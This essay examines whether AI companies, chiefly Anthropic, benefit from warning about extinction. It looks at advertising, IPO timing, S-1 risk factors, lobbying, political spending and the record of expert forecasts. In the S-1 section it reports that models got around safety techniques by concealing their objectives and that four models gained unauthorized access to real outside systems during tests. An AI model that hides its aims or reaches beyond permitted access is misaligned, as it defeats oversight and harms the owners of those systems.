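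Anthropic offers customers a similar promise. In the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) writes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways "Anthropic's main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by emphasizing its concern for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. But a bank may choose a careful supplier because it worries about leaked data and wrong answers, worries it would have even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

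Caution has also lost Anthropic at least one large customer. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has since warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. This counts against the idea that a reputation for caution only increases revenue, although the refusal wasn't a warning about extinction.

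Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Recent ones encourage viewers to let AI organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. Serazio jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails", but companies evidently prefer to advertise the everyday uses rather than the danger. His evidence therefore fits poorly with his theory that danger sells AI, at least for household customers. He could reply that viewers have already learned from news coverage that AI is powerful, so the advertisements can focus on making it look friendly.

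Anthropic came closer to using danger as a selling point in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. But the organizations could use that ability to find security flaws in their own software, whereas a risk of extinction has no comparable use for a buyer.

### Timing and prices

If companies use warnings to raise money, the warnings should cluster around fundraising. The dates in 2026 at first appear to fit this pattern. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In September, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Jones complains of no longer knowing whether a new catastrophe in the news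 is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner."

This test is unreliable because frontier companies are nearly always raising money. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1, opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO* mentions a reported funding round of $65 billion shortly before the June announcement. A warning in almost any month of that year would have come close to some kind of fundraising. A fair test would count each executive's warnings over many years, compare busy fundraising periods with quiet ones, and separate people who own shares from people who don't.

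The clearest September warning came from an employee who was leaving, which made it hard to plan publicity around. Amodei softened his warnings about lost jobs as the share sale approached, although the argument that danger sells shares predicts he would have strengthened them.

The spring funding round had already valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, according to Particle News, so the timing does not suggest that the autumn alarm created the company's value. Older warnings might have contributed to that figure, but investors also knew that annualized revenue had reached roughly $47 billion in early May.

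Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put growth over the previous three months at about 45%, which he considered slow for the company. He blamed the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors'. Only the last three weeks of the quarter came after Coxon's thread, so these figures can't show much about its effect on customers. They do suggest that customers care which model works best.

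Investors were not put off either. *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to list 825 million shares at around $70 to $78 each, for a total of between $58 billion and $64 billion. Anti-AI demonstrators gathered outside the Nasdaq in New York on the day of the IPO, which *The Superintelligence Racket*, published by In These Times, describes as the largest in history. The banks behind it collected $550 million in fees, and Amodei was reportedly going to sell about $250 million of shares, so some people had a large financial interest in the price.

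Jacobin says in a caption that the talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business." The successful share sale supports that claim, but the argument that danger sells requires the talk to have helped, and fast-growing revenue would probably have attracted buyers anyway. Prediction markets offered a continuous estimate of Anthropic's value before the IPO, and Mowshowitz notes that it fell by about 4% on the revenue news. The change in that estimate in the hours after Coxon's thread would be far better evidence of the talk's effect than the success of an offering months later.

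### What Anthropic told investors

Before an IPO, an American company must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 must describe the business and list the "risk factors" that could hurt shareholders. Investors can sue if it contains a materially false or misleading statement or omits an important fact, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an essay or a television interview.

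According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" share this concern. It also disclosed that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

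Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic wanted to talk about catastrophe. The chart that Mills published with these figures also shows 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose work presumably doesn't threaten humanity. Anthropic's list also includes ordinary risks such as losing important staff, failing to secure enough computing power and depending on a few large customers.

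Companies have a legal reason to list almost every danger, because they may be sued over one they left out if it materializes, and they risk little by mentioning an unlikely one. Anthropic had a further reason after September. Before the filing, the newsletter *The State of AI* pointed out that if the company underplayed the risk, its own alignment science lead would be on record contradicting it, and suggested that this might be the worse legal exposure. The inclusion of extinction among the risk factors is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic finds fear useful, since lawyers would probably have insisted on it even if the founders had found it embarrassing.

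Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, written in September, treated Hubinger's 10% as an embarrassment for a company about to sell shares, though it would be an asset if danger helped sell them. Semafor's business journalists called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and drafted a mock version for the lawyers.

Readers of the finished filing disagreed about how alarming it was. Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes." Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot." He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tried to sound as normal as possible. Both descriptions can be right. Hardly any other company has had to mention human extinction, but the statement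 that AI "could pose" such a risk is much milder than Hubinger's statement that the chance exceeds 10% within a decade. If Anthropic's leaders believed that fear raises the price of shares, they could have described the risk in stronger terms.

The filing does contain something like the sales pitch, in a letter to prospective shareholders that no risk rule required. In the passage Ortutay quotes, the founders linked AI's danger to its power, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Seymour had described this reasoning a month earlier in Jacobin, writing that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will, so the danger becomes a reason to fund the conscientious ones. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal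 purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and an investor who saw no danger in AI would have less reason to value that purpose.

The letter is the strongest direct evidence for the sales argument, because it shows that Anthropic tells investors about danger to explain why they should trust the company. It doesn't show how many investors bought shares for that reason. Ortutay reports that elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident at any frontier company could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Such warnings are partly routine legal disclosure, but they don't fit well with the idea that public fear is simply good for the company.

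The filing also shows that a warning and a sales pitch can share a premise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Coxon had resigned in protest at the race toward recursive self-improvement. But investors in self-improving AI are paying for the capability, and they might pay more if it came without the danger.

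Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The form requires this focus because its purpose is to protect people who buy shares. A prospectus is therefore a better guide to what a company thinks could lower its share price than to what it thinks could happen to the world.

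### Whether rivals copied the pitch

Companies usually copy advertising that works, so if fear of extinction sold AI, the richest technology companies should have adopted it. Most of them haven't. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. The same year, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Amazon's Andy Jassy praised the benefits of AI at length in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so a company can profit from AI without frightening people.

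This is fairly strong evidence against the broad claim that the industry sells AI by warning of doom, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that some companies benefit from such warnings. If warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic make AI look powerful, they also help sell Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can benefit even while Huang sounds relaxed. Microsoft and Amazon also had large businesses to protect, whereas a new laboratory has to persuade people to give it money or leave good jobs before it has anything to show them.

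The narrower claim fits OpenAI in 2015 well, since fear of what Google might do with AI helped bring in Elon Musk's donations. As OpenAI grew, Altman talked less about extinction, and in a September 2024 essay on the future, the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the labor market. A critic can reasonably see self-interest in this change, but it made his message less alarming.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in 2024 that if AI companies had ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did. Anthropic's accounts mostly support his claim. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. But it still needs money. Rijo puts its commitments for computing power at $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. As Serazio argues, a company with obligations that large needs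 investors to believe that its technology will become extraordinarily powerful. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, which gives investors a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on fear of extinction.

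## Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

AI companies need the support of legislators as well as investors, because laws determine what they may build and who pays when something goes wrong. Many critics therefore think the warnings are aimed mainly at governments. But other people, who have also spent heavily, gain when legislators and the public stay calm.

### Baptists and bootleggers

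Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on safety audits. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audits, but most startups would go bankrupt. The large company might welcome the law even if the audits made nobody safer.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how some laws win support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because they made money when the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The Baptists were sincere, and they may have been right that people drank too much.

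The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit if governments let only a few approved companies sell it, protected from startups and from free, downloadable models. That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with such models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

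The accusers also had interests. Andreessen and Ng invest in startups that strict rules might burden, Meta was giving away the kind of model that a licensing system might have stopped, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. They could still be right. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, as a bootlegger in Yandle's story would, although he also wanted to spare small companies. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which is hard to explain as a plot by large technology companies. But Hinton still fits Yandle's story as a Baptist, someone who supports regulation out of conviction.

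### What the companies did about actual bills

If the leading companies warn of extinction to get strict rules, they should support them when somebody proposes them. California's SB 1047 was a good test. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) complains that the company refused to back the bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

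So two companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement a year earlier fought a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that they wanted strict rules. It fits better with a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite."

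California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. Google largely left the opposition to trade associations, and Meta set up a political committee in California to support candidates who favored light regulation of AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signing, but the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, had run ads against the bill.

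Some critics charge that large AI companies support regulation because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. The size thresholds in the two California bills are evidence against this, since they put most of the burden on the companies issuing the warnings. Startups still had a reasonable objection to SB 1047. Many build on models that larger companies give away, and Meta might have stopped giving its models away if it could be sued over what others did with them. Anthropic had less to lose from the bill because it doesn't give away its main models.

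### A weak law as a shield

A company can also capture regulation by getting a weak law passed that prevents stronger ones. In the United States, companies usually do this through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025, lobbyists for Google and Meta urged the Senate to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI had also asked the White House for relief from state rules. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He did not object to pre-emption itself, and suggested that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws.

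In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

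In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced that July. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. State courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

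*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the company had shared the draft bill with a few congressional offices and that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He also promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because he thinks a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for.

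The draft is probably the best evidence that Anthropic tries to shape regulation in its own favor. But Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get more regulation, whereas this bill would have protected it from some regulation. Hashim argues that the company had become a target of the Trump administration and was trying to protect itself from officials who might abuse a power to block models. That fear, which is of government rather than of AI, is reasonable for a company whose products the president had told federal agencies to stop using.

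It is hard to infer a company's motives from its support for pre-emption alone, because nearly every serious federal proposal includes it. The House bill began as a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the government to block unsafe models. A company may ask Congress to override the states because it wants one strict national rule or because it wants no rule at all.

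### Fear as a way to postpone regulation

Andreessen worries that fear of extinction will produce too much regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In Kayser-Bril's account, tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about a future catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

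The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which was under negotiation in 2023. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. Time magazine had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI quietly lobbied European officials to lighten the Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Time's report is good evidence that OpenAI wanted weaker rules, but not that it used the fear of extinction to get them.

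The EU passed the Act in 2024 anyway. It set rules on present harms such as biased hiring software and added extra duties for the most capable models. Officials who later wanted to loosen it mostly argued that Europe was falling behind economically, which is an argument for calm. Kayser-Bril also complains that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. This is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who was starting a new AI company at the time, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

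The claim that officials' attention shifted has some support. At least one White House report from 2016 mentioned extinction, but only as a distant possibility that should hardly affect current policy. By 2023 heads of government were discussing it. That doesn't show whether they neglected present harms as a result, but experimenters have tested a version of that question on ordinary readers.

### Political money on both sides

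In the 2026 midterm elections, both camps spent money through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

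The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave much more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million in July, after giving the same amount in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money must not go to elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the gift can free other donors' money for elections. Public First Action could also spend the gift on persuasion. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the campaign it announced in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.

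The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

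Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge suggests that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than the AI industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of their combined $250 million to cryptocurrency.

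Both companies at the center of the dispute also lobby directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. These are small sums for the companies. The $40 million Anthropic gave Public First Action was about five hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the gifts show which policy it preferred but not how much it would sacrifice for safety.

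### What the warnings have cost

Amodei's call for companies to slow down led to a lawsuit within a week. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable.

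American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Similar statements by four executives on the same day do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also believes that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

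The suspicion behind the case is reasonable. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year on new models to keep up with each other. If both cut that to $25 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $25 billion, while customers wait longer for better products. This agreement would be profitable even if AI were harmless, and it would help the leading company stay ahead. But if AI is dangerous, the same agreement might be what everybody needs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other will too.

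AI stocks fell that week as investors reacted badly to the calls for restraint, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. The fall doesn't show how a slowdown would have affected Anthropic, which wasn't yet listed, and companies postpone share sales for many reasons. But if fear of AI caused the delay, it would be a real cost, because the offering was valued at more than a trillion dollars. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

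Opponents can also quote a company's warnings against it. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute publicized a statement against the company's political influence and its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. It quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger. Opponents would have found it harder to accuse the company of risking extinction if it had never mentioned that possibility.

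### People who warn without owning a company

In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses campaigners more harshly than she does Altman. She writes that Altman at least has a product to advertise, whereas for some people "AI panic is their product". Her examples are Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. She adds that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros of funding for 2021.

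In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Without such donors, many safety organizations would be much smaller or would not exist.

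A foundation can hire people who already agree with it, so it does not have to pay anyone to change their mind. The people it hires will then produce more papers and interviews than unpaid people who disagree. Everyone involved may be sincere, but the public will still get a distorted idea of how common worry about AI is. A journalist who hears the same warning from five organizations should check whether they share a funder.

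Some of the donors also have a stake in the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and the Future of Life Institute. Such ties might lead groups to go easy on Anthropic, though the institute's attack on the eve of the share sale is evidence against this in its own case.

University researchers can get grants for work on catastrophic risk, but they can also get money from the industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Neither kind of funding proves that money shaped a professor's opinion, and a computer scientist with tenure can usually find funding for a less controversial subject.

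If attention corrupts people who warn about AI, it can also corrupt their critics, who sell books and attract audiences too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but *The AI Con* and *AI Snake Oil* also found publishers and readers. Weiss-Blatt herself writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

### Reasons to reassure

The financial incentives to sound calm are larger than those to sound alarmed. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company loses money if a frightened government limits what the company can sell. A bank that depends on a model wants to hear that it will work as intended, and the salesperson wants to say so. Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling reporters in September 2026 that the United States can't pause because China won't. A company that wants government contracts or permission to export its products has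 a reason not to argue with him.

Nvidia clearly gains from calm, because a slowdown in training would reduce its chip sales and fear of powerful AI in Chinese hands is one of the main arguments for limiting its exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticized people who predict doom, and in 2025 he accused Amodei of thinking that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Huang may be right, but Nvidia's interests give him a reason to make these criticisms either way.

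Contracts can also keep people quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement that barred OpenAI's former employees from criticizing it, but others signed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. While the agreements were in force, people who had signed could call the company safe but could not criticize it, so outsiders heard less criticism than insiders felt.

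Professional skeptics also have interests to protect. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of language models, and would find it embarrassing if they led to superintelligence. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing a different kind of AI, so he now gains if investors think language models are a dead end. But skepticism doesn't always pay, since researchers who thought AI was overrated have seen colleagues earn fortunes since 2023 by joining the companies that sell it.

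The table lists each group's likely incentives next to what it has done.

| Actor | Gain from alarm | Gain from calm | Observed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust of worried recruits and cautious customers; a slowdown might preserve its lead | Fewer limits on its models; better relations with Washington | Endorsed SB 53; gave $40 million to Public First Action; circulated a weak federal bill |
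| OpenAI | Reputation for powerful technology; licensing could burden rivals | Lighter rules; fewer worries for investors | Altman asked for licensing; the company opposed SB 1047; its president funded Leading the Future |
| Google and Meta | Costly rules could hold back small rivals | Freedom to add AI to products that billions use | Opposed SB 1047; lobbied for a ban on state AI laws |
| Nvidia | Its chips seem more important | More chip sales and fewer export limits | Huang criticizes predictions of doom |
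| Andreessen and Horowitz | Very little | Fewer rules for the startups they invest in | Gave $50 million to Leading the Future |
| Safety organizations | Donations, staff and influence | Very little | Campaign for stricter rules, sometimes against Anthropic |
| University researchers | Grants for safety research | Industry grants and jobs | Prominent researchers on both sides |
| Professional skeptics | More claims to debunk | Reputation for having been right | Criticize the warnings in books and newsletters |

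Judging by the laws they fought, most of the AI companies have gained more from calm than from alarm. Anthropic is the main exception, but even Anthropic wanted limits on the government's power to stop its models.

### What a motive can tell us

A person's motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warning about extinction because he might benefit from it would also have to reject Huang's reassurance because Nvidia might benefit from that, which would rule out both positions on the risk.

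A speaker's motive can change how much a statement should persuade us. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An engineer with nothing to gain would call it dangerous 80% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so that engineer's warning should raise your estimate from 10% to about 31%. An engineer who profits from alarm would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it was and 60% of the time if it wasn't, so that engineer's warning should raise your estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

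If somebody would say the model was dangerous whether or not it was, their warning isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10%. People make a mistake when they treat a self-interested warning as evidence of safety and lower their estimate. A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it. If an executive whose share price would suffer gives the warning 40% of the time when the model is dangerous and only 5% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 47%. For the same reason, a safety organization's announcement that the danger had shrunk would deserve more attention than a chip company's.

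It is hard to know which of these people Amodei resembles, since he has reasons to sound both worried and calm. His motives matter a great deal when he describes how an unreleased model behaved in a test that only his company saw, but not when he gives an argument that anyone can check. Independent auditors would reduce the need to trust him, provided that the company could not pick the least demanding one, which critics fear Anthropic's draft bill would allow. Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but the public would still have to trust OpenAI's reports.

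## How good experts' forecasts about AI have been

Experts' past predictions are better evidence of whether they are mistaken than their motives are. Many people who have estimated the chance of human extinction have also predicted nearer events, such as how well AI would do in a mathematics contest, and some of those predictions can now be checked. If worried experts habitually exaggerate, their predictions should have overestimated AI's progress.

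### The 2022 tournament

A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. According to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, the term covers people who finished in the top 2% in any year of a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. Most superforecasters are not AI specialists and are known for predicting political events a few months or years ahead.

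The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, they forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed the arguments of another mixed team. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

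Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward forecasters for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think hard about a distant question, but forecasters who share a mistake can still score well.

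In the forecasting tournament reported by Karger and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after four months of argument. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### Which group was closer

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

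| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the less worried group was further off. If the experts had been exaggerating what AI would soon be able to do, they would have predicted more progress than occurred.

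Across all the scored questions, though, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which helped their forecasts about AI but hurt those about hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

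### How far one surprise should shift trust

Suppose that before the olympiad result you thought the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. The experts had given that result about a 9% chance, and the superforecasters about 2%. The result was therefore 4.5 times as likely on the experts' picture, so your odds in favor of their picture should move from 1:1 to 4.5:1, or from 50% to 82%. With the unrounded forecasts, the ratio is 3.7 and the probability rises to 79%.

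The ratios for the other three results are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, you could multiply their ratios to get about 65, which would raise your trust to more than 98%. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so anybody who misjudged that was likely to miss all of them. In the extreme case, any AI good enough for olympiad gold would also reach the other three scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold medal, and the combined ratio would be only 3.7. The right ratio is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much nearer to 3.7.

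The calculation also compares only the experts and the superforecasters. The experts did better on this question, but they were still badly wrong. If a third person had given the gold medal a 60% chance, and you had trusted all three views equally before the result, you should now put 85% of your trust in that person's view, 12% in the experts' and 3% in the superforecasters'.

### Dates that came early

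Besides the risk of catastrophe, ESPAI asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. Their date for a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023.

The forecast dates are unreliable. Respondents put AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation about seventy years apart, though these are nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The 13-year shift between surveys is better evidence than any single date, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions both times.

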